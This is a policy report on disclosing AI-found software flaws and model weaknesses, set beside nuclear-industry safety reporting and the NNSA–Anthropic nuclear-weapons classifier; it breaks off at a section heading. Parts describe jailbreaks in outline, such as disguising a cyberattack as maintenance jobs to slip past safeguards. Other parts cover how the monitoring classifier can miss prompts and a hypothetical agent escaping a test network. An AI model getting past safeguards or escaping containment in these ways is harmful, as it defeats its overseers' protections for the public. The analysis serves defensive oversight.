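AI bug finding almost certainly raises *r*, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. ARI (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos had identified thousands of serious flaws, compared with single or double digits for AI models a year earlier. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported that the flaws AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run code on a remote machine. An intelligence agency would particularly want to keep such flaws.

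Schwartz, who now runs a cybersecurity industry group, said at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy event that one company had needed about 50 urgent patches two years earlier. With Mythos, it was facing as many as 40 serious flaws a day, roughly the number the whole US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. This is a secondhand account of one company, and a software maker searching its own code has advantages an outsider lacks. Even so, the government now discloses very few flaws compared with what a single company can find.

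Outsiders can find many flaws and still be unlikely to rediscover a particular one. If a product contains 10,000 flaws and outsiders find 1,000 of them at random in a year, any given flaw has a 10% chance of being among them. But AI models don't search at random. Two people who point the same model at the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, so *r* depends on how the agency found the flaw. A flaw that an NSA specialist discovered through months of original work may stay secret for a long time. But if the flaw turned up while the NSA was testing Mythos, it is a poor candidate for secrecy, because every other customer with access to Mythos can look for it too. Once open-weight models catch up, anyone may be able to. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to AI bug finding in China as well as the United States, and rediscovery in China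 is the kind American officials fear most.

A flaw has an even chance of lasting one year at a yearly rate of 50%, and almost 12 years at RAND's rate. The board's yearly reviews made some sense at RAND's rate, because the risk between reviews was about 6%. To keep the risk that low at a rate of 50%, the board would have to review every withheld flaw each month.

A higher *r* also makes a flaw less valuable to the agency that keeps it. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes this as a shrinking pool of exploits for governments. It would be a mistake for an agency to react by keeping more flaws in widely used software to make up for how soon each one stops working. Others will soon find those flaws too, so hospitals and utilities urgently need to repair them.

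Other parts of the security field are already shortening their deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, has long given software makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. A flaw disputed in the equities process might still be waiting for the board after 30 days.

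The White House has not published a revised charter. In September, *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) argued that the surge in flaws discovered by AI means the United States must change how it keeps them for offensive operations. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an update. Agencies may already have changed how they choose flaws for review without telling the public, since the law requires them to report significant changes only to the intelligence committees.

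### Gold Eagle

The administration has responded to the surge mainly with a separate program. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate searches for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first.

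The White House (2026) announced the program in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. Reports arrive through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for disclosing flaws. Government and industry engineers then work on the most urgent ones. An official told reporters that the program would use Mythos to look for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At launch, the staff were still building a way to distribute the results without leaking them.

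Gold Eagle could help with what happens after the government tells a maker about a flaw, which the equities process doesn't cover. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a finding that exploits arrive an average of seven days before patches. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's jailbreak report, told the publication that a clearinghouse would have "real value" if it removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Agencies also know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can tell a small utility which patch to install first.

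Moussouris had serious doubts about the execution, however. The Carnegie Mellon team that handles the reports doesn't have enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, and EternalBlue shows that even the NSA can lose such secrets. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Corridor, argued that the government should rebuild CISA, which already had this job and has lost many of its staff. The Treasury has useful contacts in banking, since large banks were among the first to use Mythos, but it has no experience of coordinating repairs across all industries.

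Companies also face legal risks. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cited a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. The program relies on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law firm Wiley noted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that this law was due to expire on September 30. The official at the launch said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

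It is unclear how Gold Eagle fits with the equities process. The charter exempts flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly, which should cover most reports to the clearinghouse. But the earlier secret policy explicitly included flaws that companies and allies had disclosed to the government. No public rule bars the NSA from using a flaw from Gold Eagle while the software's maker works on a patch. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists related open questions, including how long findings will stay among participants and whether the program will share all of them in the same way. A researcher who suspects that an agency might exploit a reported flaw will probably go straight to the maker. Officials could remove that suspicion by publicly promising that no agency will exploit a flaw it learns about through Gold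 Eagle.

### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA both attacks and defends networks, so it can benefit from keeping a flaw secret or from getting it fixed. Other agencies can outvote it in the equities process. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA more control over AI findings than it has in that process, because its director designates which frontier models are covered.

The NSA also wants to use the models it evaluates. In April 2026, Mitchell reported that it was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that officials were finalizing a classified contract to preserve the agency's access to Anthropic's products. In August, the NSA's deputy director said, "We want access to all the models", according to DiMolfetta. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, reasonably argued that it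 would be "insane" not to provide the agency with the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). But an agency negotiating with a company for access to a model shouldn't also make the final decision about what the company learns about that model.

The strength of the conflict depends on which version of a model the NSA has. Suppose its staff discover a prompt that gets Mythos to write exploits the model's safeguards should block. The agency loses nothing by reporting the prompt if the company already gives it a version without those safeguards, but if it has only the ordinary version, a fix would take away something it can use. In June, Defense One (2026) relayed a report that the NSA's red teams had lost their access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. Losing authorized access gives an agency more reason to keep a jailbreak secret. It has even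 more reason to do so with a Chinese model that foreign officials use, since the developer would never give the NSA a special version.

No public evidence shows that the NSA has hidden a finding from an American AI developer for its own use. In the Fable case, it pressed for a repair and rejected Anthropic's first attempt as inadequate. Healey and Daniel also recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the makers about some especially dangerous software flaws. The agency may well behave responsibly in most cases, but outsiders can't check this.

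### Would the process work for AI findings?

The charter would cover only part of the finding in the water company example. The flaw in the remote-access software clearly qualifies. The model's ability to break into networks doesn't, because it isn't a defect, and defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws. The jailbreak is borderline. It defeats a security measure, but with ordinary prompts, and the charter's definitions exclude misuse of a product's existing features. The software maker would therefore get a presumption of disclosure, deadlines and a vote by ten agencies. The AI company whose model found the flaw would depend on section 3(a) of the executive order, which provides none of these.

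Extending the charter to cover capabilities would be difficult, first because a capability has no single patch. Microsoft could close the EternalBlue flaw for every user who installed one update. An AI company can add filters, retrain the model to refuse, or restrict who uses it, but a new jailbreak may defeat any of these measures, and they may also obstruct defenders. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. A board therefore can't expect disclosing a capability to end the danger, as it often can with a software flaw.

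A dangerous capability is also rarely limited to one company's models. If one leading model can take over a water company's pumps, its rivals will probably be able to do so soon, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on several. The board would have to decide whether to tell one developer or all of them, including foreign ones. The software field has some experience with notifying many companies, because a flaw in a shared component can affect thousands of products, and researchers have proposed similar coordinated disclosure for AI. But software makers can usually install the same fix, while each AI developer has to build and test its own.

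The exemption for partner agreements would weaken an AI process even more than it weakens the one for software. Section 3(b) of the executive order requires nondisclosure protections when companies give the government access to their models, so exempting everything covered by such agreements would exclude most of the findings the process was supposed to review.

These objections are strong against treating a capability like a software flaw but much weaker against copying the way agencies weigh their interests. Under the current order, the NSA could learn that a model can attack water companies and would not have to consult the agencies that protect them. Under a procedure like the charter's, Homeland Security could argue for the water companies, Commerce for the developers and State for allied governments, all within fixed deadlines. The health department, which has no permanent seat on the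 existing board, would need one for biological findings.

The board would have to vote on each part of a finding separately. It might send the severity score to utilities, give the jailbreak only to the developer and keep the NSA's test methods secret. Telling a developer about a confirmed weakness in its own model should not normally require a vote, since eight weeks of deliberation would far exceed the 30 days the government has to examine a model. The board could vote on such disclosures only when an agency wants an exception.

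Someone other than the NSA should run the secretariat. CAISI is one candidate because it already chairs the TRAINS taskforce, but after its turmoil in 2026 it may be too weak to hold the NSA to deadlines. The National Cyber Director would have more authority but fewer technical staff.

The software process's record gives only limited support for copying it for AI. The public knows that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in one year, but not how many they kept or whether the board's reasons were good. An AI version would need to publish how many findings it withheld and how many its exemptions excluded. It would also need a much shorter review cycle. If open-weight models keep catching up within months, a board that reviewed a secret severity score only once a year could still be withholding it after anyone with a suitable computer could download a model with the same ability.

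## Confidential reporting in the nuclear power industry

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A gauge suggested that the system was filling up, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply when they should have left it running. After about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event did no serious harm.

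On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor, like the one at Davis-Besse, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also trusted the gauge, and they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This reactor was close to full power. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, describes that event as starting almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island.

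Several engineers had seen the danger in time. More than a year before the accident, one at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. A senior engineer there also asked the company to give operators more precise instructions. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, warned that operators would probably make this mistake. An engineer at another utility sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis that April, and the company took nine months to reply. Neither the company nor the NRC passed any of these warnings on to the plants. Babcock & Wilcox also had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times.

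The warnings didn't get through because no one had the job of sending them to every plant with the same reactor. They were unclassified, and nobody had much reason to hide them. Even if someone had sent them to Three Mile Island, they might not have reached the people who needed them. Analysts there with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the reports could then take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

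### What the industry built

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit, in 1979, within months of the accident. Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States is a member, and the members run it. Its board in 2007 consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to a description in the NRC's files. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* adds that INPO has an advisory council of 9 to 15 people from outside the membership, mainly from outside the industry.

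INPO's event reports directly address the failure of 1977. When something goes wrong at a plant, INPO's analysts work out the cause, decide whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and send the other plants a report with recommendations. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities also visit each plant regularly. INPO explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that when reviewers find a large enough gap in a plant's performance, they document it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and work with the plant to close it. Reviewers also check whether the plant has acted on the most important recommendations from earlier events.

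After a review, INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It gives the rating to the utility's chief executive, and the other chief executives learn at a private meeting who did well or badly. The industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. An executive who ignores INPO's advice therefore risks higher insurance costs and embarrassment in front of the other chief executives.

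Pressure from colleagues sometimes worked only with help from the regulator. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner demanding a change in its corporate culture, and its two top executives soon left.

Operators and governments built similar channels between countries. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to exchange event reports and review one another's plants. National regulators share reports through the Incident Reporting System, which two intergovernmental nuclear agencies run together. A regulator writes up an event that others could learn from, and its counterparts in the participating countries receive the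 full account.

The NRC also runs a public channel. American plants must notify it of specified events, the most urgent within an hour, and must send a written report on many of them within 60 days. The NRC publishes most of these notifications and reports, along with information notices that warn all plants about a problem.

| Channel | Who contributes | Who receives the details | What the public sees |
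|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | US plant operators | Members, some other companies in the industry, the NRC | Very little |
| WANO | Operators worldwide | Other operators | General statistics and summaries |
| Incident Reporting System | National regulators | Regulators in participating countries | Periodic summaries |
| NRC event reports | US plant operators, by law | Everyone | Most reports, except security details |

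INPO's confidential reporting runs alongside public reporting, so less is secret than it seems. If a valve sticks open at an American plant today, the public can generally find out that it happened and how serious it was. INPO's confidential report can add which supervisor ignored an alarm, or why the night shift had stopped following the procedure. The equivalent for an AI capability finding would be to make public that the capability exists and how severe it is, and to keep the candid explanation within the industry.

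### Candor in exchange for confidentiality

INPO needs plant workers to describe their own and their colleagues' mistakes. A worker who expects the account to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has good reason to leave out the worst part. INPO therefore shares its reports only on condition that recipients don't pass them on without its consent. It has shared them with the NRC on these terms since 1982, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1991 opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the lawsuit that tested the arrangement.

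The suit began after the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the NRC for the reports in 1984 under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused under Exemption 4. Agencies usually use this exemption to withhold trade secrets and confidential business information that private parties have given them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 4*.

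Under a 1974 precedent, business information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the provider's competitive position. The NRC struggled to meet the first condition because it licenses every plant and could order the plants to hand over the reports if INPO stopped volunteering them.

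In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit changed the rule by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information that the government requires, but held that volunteered business information is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports easily met that standard. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1993 (Department of Justice, *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4*, 1993).

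The court had little evidence that confidentiality made plant workers more candid. In 1991, a three-judge panel had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court vacated that opinion and called it "a matter of common sense" that broken confidences would end cooperation. That is plausible, and many accident investigators would agree, but the court never established how much less workers would have said without confidentiality, or whether removing their names from the reports would have protected them well enough.

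Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, dissented. She objected that companies could now make a category of information confidential merely by keeping it back long enough to establish a custom of withholding it, and that no judge would check whether the custom was reasonable.

Critical Mass objected more broadly that an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing that companies would volunteer what the agency had the power to demand. It alleged that the NRC had planned to greatly expand mandatory reporting but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Act doesn't oblige agencies to use their powers in the way that gives the public the most information. That is a sound reading of the Act, but it doesn't make the arrangement good policy.

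Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined part of this concern in 1991. It found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But in some instances the NRC had not issued an information notice after finding that INPO had already alerted the industry. This probably made little difference to the plants, which had INPO's warning, but it left the public without a notice it could have read.

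In 2019, the Supreme Court changed the Freedom of Information Act's rule for all business information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual stores received through the food stamp program. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm and held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. This rule covers both required and volunteered information, so the appeals court's 1992 distinction between them now matters much less. The court left open what happens if the government makes no promise. Separately, a 2016 amendment to the Act lets agencies withhold records only if they foresee harm from releasing them.

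Under these rules, CAISI could probably refuse to release a jailbreak report that an AI company gave it in confidence, if the company normally keeps such reports private. The exemption applies less clearly to CAISI's own conclusions, because it covers information the government obtains from others. It also doesn't justify hiding a program's general rules, an issue in the lawsuit over the US testing framework.

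### Warnings that arrived and failed

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the 1977 event occurred, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized cooling water.

The industry already knew about boric acid corrosion. The NRC had warned plants about it in 1988, and in 1991 a French plant had found the kind of crack that lets the acid leak out. In 2001 the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect for cracks by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002. The NRC's review concluded that the agency, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to follow up adequately on problems at other plants. In 2006 Davis-Besse's operator agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its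 employees had misled the NRC.

This failure is more troubling for INPO than the one in 1977 because channels for sharing warnings existed by 2002. Reviewers visited the plant regularly and the warnings had reached it, but sharing them did not make its managers act. Managers willing to mislead a regulator could probably mislead visiting colleagues too. An AI company can likewise log a jailbreak reported by a rival and never test its own model against it.

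The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 exposed other weaknesses. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tepco, belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviews then concentrated on how people ran a plant and did not examine whether its design could survive a large flood. A plant could therefore do well in a review that missed its greatest danger. The danger of flooding was already known. A storm in 1999 had flooded a French plant and disabled some of its safety equipment, and Tepco's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami far higher than Fukushima Daiichi's defenses was possible. After the disaster, WANO made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

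One finding failed to reach Tepco partly because of secrecy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for explosions or fires that could destroy large parts of a plant, for example by arranging other ways to keep the fuel cool. It kept the details from the public because they could help terrorists, but it briefed Japanese regulators, who did not pass the measures on to Japanese plants. An investigation by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the regulators had passed the measures on and Tepco had put them in place.

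Something very similar could happen to an AI finding that the NSA gives to British intelligence. In this case, one government successfully shared the information with another, but the people who operated the equipment received none of it. A terrorist would have learned very little from the measures themselves, such as having spare pumps and knowing how to connect them. A sanitized version could have left out the attack scenarios and still described these measures.

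### Ratings the public can't see

People who live near a reactor can't look up its INPO rating. The NRC (2020) has released documents that include INPO's evaluations of several plants from 1981 to 1983, but these are too old to help anyone judge a plant today.

INPO's defenders reasonably argue that keeping ratings private lets reviewers be blunt. If a bad rating could lower a utility's share price, the utility's lawyers would contest it, and reviewers would soften their judgments to avoid the dispute. But outsiders can't tell whether private ratings are accurate. They can't check, for instance, whether INPO rated Davis-Besse highly in the years when acid was eating through its reactor lid.

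American reactors now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in 1979, and no American plant has had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. But the NRC tightened its rules and inspections over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The two organisations are also close, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Ninth National Report* (2022), the government's account of its nuclear safety to other countries.

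The public has a partial substitute for the private ratings, because the NRC also inspects plants and publishes its assessment of each one. Private ratings would leave the public less informed about AI, because CAISI has no power to inspect AI companies and the administration has restricted what CAISI can publish about their models.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Since March 2025, AI companies have had a modest channel of their own through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI developers founded in 2023 and still support. As of June 2026, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

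The members' voluntary agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats**, such as the identity and methods of people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model.
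- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and detecting misuse. Suppose Microsoft discovers that disguising a cyberattack as a series of maintenance jobs gets past its model's safeguards. Microsoft can send the technique to the other five companies, which may use it to test and repair their own models but not to learn how to make a competing product more capable.

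The Frontier Model Forum has published only general information about the results of its information-sharing agreement. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on cybersecurity and biology prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives the number of reports, the time a repair took, or an example of a company fixing a weakness because another had warned it.

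In one reported use, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that cites Bloomberg. The copying is done by distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Meserole (2026), the forum's director, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so preventing it has a safety benefit. But because distillation also takes business from all three companies, their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would share a weakness that embarrasses only one of them.

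Amazon and Anthropic were both members, so the Fable case would have been a natural test of the agreement. The main accounts of how Amazon reported the jailbreak do not mention the forum. The other four members may have received the technique privately. If they didn't, the agreement failed to spread a finding so important that the government shut down two models over it.

### What the forum lacks beside INPO

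| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear plant operator | Six AI companies |
| Inspection | Regular visits to each plant | None in the published terms |
| Ratings | A private score for each plant | A proposed scale for jailbreaks, none for companies |
| Cost of ignoring a warning | A worse score, higher premiums, pressure from other executives | No published penalty |
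| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can shut a plant | CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements |
| Public record | Plants must also report events to the NRC | Mainly what companies choose to publish |

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the forum had proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. The security field has a similar scale for software flaws. Anthropic and the government had no such scale for jailbreaks during the Fable dispute. Unlike INPO's ratings, the proposed scale does not cover the organisation that is supposed to fix the weakness.

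Inspection is probably the most important thing missing. The companies that receive Microsoft's invented maintenance-job jailbreak have no published duty to test it, and nobody visits to check whether they did. Full inspections by rivals would be hard to arrange, because a Google engineer spending two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a great deal about its products. A much narrower review could still be useful. An independent evaluator could ask each member which shared jailbreaks it had tested, how many had worked and how long the fixes took, without needing to see how the company trains its models.

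### Would the bargain work for AI companies?

American reactor operators have an unusual financial reason to care about each other's mistakes. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator must pay into a common fund to cover it, up to a limit. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the operators realize they were insuring one another, and that they immediately set up INPO as a result. They had little to lose by being open, because most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies. A company in Ohio could help a plant in Pennsylvania without losing a customer. INPO also survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, but by then it was well established and had the NRC's support.

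AI companies compete for the same customers everywhere. When Fable went offline for 18 days, its users could switch to a rival within minutes. A company that finds a weakness in its own model might therefore prefer to fix it quietly, even if other models probably have the same weakness.

In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies are nonetheless hostages of one another and could learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. If one company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may feel free or compelled to do the same. This gives the companies a reason to want common rules, but a weaker reason to tell a competitor about a flaw. The prospect of strict laws after a disaster is closer to the nuclear case, since such laws would affect them all, but it is less certain than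 a bill that every company knows it must pay.

Congress could create a similar shared liability for AI companies. In a hypothetical scheme, six companies would split any damage above $1 billion from a catastrophe that one of their models had helped to cause. A $7 billion cyberattack would then cost each of them $1 billion, so each would want to know how good the others' safeguards were. But responsibility would be harder to establish than in a nuclear accident, where investigators can usually tell which reactor melted down. An attacker might use three models, including an open-weight model from a developer outside the scheme, and investigators might not be able to tell which one made the difference. Small developers also couldn't afford an equal share.

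Sharing warnings is also more dangerous in AI than in nuclear power. A report about a stuck valve is of little use to a criminal, so INPO can send it to thousands of people. A jailbreak is a working tool for misuse, and a collection of jailbreaks from six companies would be worth stealing, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit was. The forum has good reason to keep the techniques among a few engineers, but less reason to restrict the news that a serious jailbreak exists and affects several models.

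Legal uncertainty may also discourage sharing. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision partly settles the question of public disclosure in the companies' favor. The antitrust concern is harder to dismiss, because competitors who privately discuss what their products can do could also discuss when to release them.

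Meserole also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, since trusted relationships take time to build. This advice is sensible but limited. The Critical Mass Energy Project criticized a similar approach in the 1980s, alleging that a voluntary channel had replaced mandatory reports that the public could have read. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that formal incident reporting has a separate purpose. It wants precise definitions of what companies must report, and it prefers to leave less serious incidents and early warning signs to voluntary channels. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to the government.

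Both concerns are reasonable, since a regulator that receives a report about every odd answer from a chatbot will miss the important ones. But a narrow definition would leave out early warnings like the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which ended without serious harm. A reporting rule for AI could include near misses that would have been serious under slightly different conditions, such as when an agent breaks out of a test network but finds nothing valuable to attack. The company would tell the government what had happened and how bad it could have been. Its engineers' frank account of who had made which mistake could stay confidential, as such accounts do at INPO.

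## Sharing nuclear safeguards without sharing weapons secrets

Japanese reactor operators could have kept spare pumps ready without seeing the NRC's scenarios for a terrorist attack. An AI company can likewise try to stop its model from helping people build nuclear weapons without the company itself learning how to build them, as long as experts who do know help design the safeguard. The NNSA and Anthropic have done this with a classifier that flags suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons.

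### How the classifier was built

Much of what a tester would need to know about weapon design is Restricted Data, which Anthropic's ordinary staff can't see, so the partners brought the model into a classified environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The pilot program, due to run until February 2025, later included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a setting like this, a weapons expert can ask a classified question and check the answer against classified facts without either leaving the government's systems.

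After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, written at a classification level that it could share with the company. According to Anthropic, the indicators distinguish potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. A hypothetical indicator might be that a user asks how to buy enrichment equipment without alerting inspectors, which an engineer can look for without knowing anything secret.

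Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They couldn't test it on the NNSA's classified material, and they didn't want to give the government their customers' conversations. So they took example prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

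| Step | What crossed the boundary | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| Classified testing | Claude, into a government environment | The facts that testers checked its answers against |
| Risk indicators | A list, to Anthropic | Any classified reason for including an item |
| Test prompts | Examples to Anthropic, synthetic prompts and scores to the NNSA | Classified prompts and real users' conversations |
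| Feedback | Whether the labels were right | Any classified reason why |

Even a yes or no can reveal a secret, so the feedback needs care. In the 1970s, American scientists helped France's nuclear weapons program through "negative guidance," in which French designers described their ideas and the Americans indicated which ones were dead ends. The NNSA's feedback to Anthropic should reveal much less, since it concerns whether a conversation is suspicious, not whether a design would work. But if a company submitted 300 variations on one design and asked which were dangerous, the answers would amount to design advice.

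### What the test figures mean

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These three figures also imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. With no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons prompt. The misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones.

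The classifier got all 80 harmless prompts right, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if those prompts were typical of harmless conversations, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7% would get all 80 right about one time in 20. This matters because concerning conversations are rare in real use. The table assumes 100,000 hypothetical conversations about nuclear subjects, including ten concerning ones, of which the classifier catches nine or ten.

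| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 100 | About 9% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | About 1% |
| 3.7% | About 3,700 | About 0.3% |

The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began using it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier is therefore more useful for selecting conversations to review than for deciding which ones are dangerous. Because the second system reviews only flagged conversations, it can't catch a dangerous one that the classifier missed.

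Anthropic's main evidence of a successful catch is that the classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude. They didn't know the classifier was running, so this is better evidence than the synthetic test. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, and a spy would try to sound harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) said the classifier could tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets, which is more than the published tests support.

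Coverage was also limited at first. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". If it had covered, say, one conversation in ten, it would have had only about a 9% chance of detecting any given weapons conversation.

### What Anthropic can't check

The classifier and its test both came from material the NNSA supplied. The 94.8% therefore measures how well Anthropic reproduced the NNSA's judgment, which may differ from how well the classifier detects danger. For example, the NNSA might know ten routes to a weapon but be able to describe the warning signs of only eight without revealing secrets. A classifier that recognized all eight would get a perfect score, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing about the other two.

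The company also can't tell whether Claude's answer in a flagged conversation was correct. It can suspend a suspicious user without knowing this, but correctness matters a great deal in deciding whether to retrain the model, because a model that confidently gives wrong designs is much less dangerous than one that gives right ones. The government's testers could judge whether the designs were right, but Anthropic's announcement of the classifier doesn't include their conclusions about Claude itself.

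The NNSA doesn't see users' conversations, so it has to rely on Anthropic's account of how the classifier performs in practice. One partial solution would be to copy the finished classifier into the classified environment and run it on prompts too sensitive to share. The NNSA could then report only the number of prompts it missed, such as 30 of 100. Anthropic wouldn't know what to fix, but it would know its published detection rate was too optimistic and could ask for a broader list of indicators.

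### Extending it to other companies

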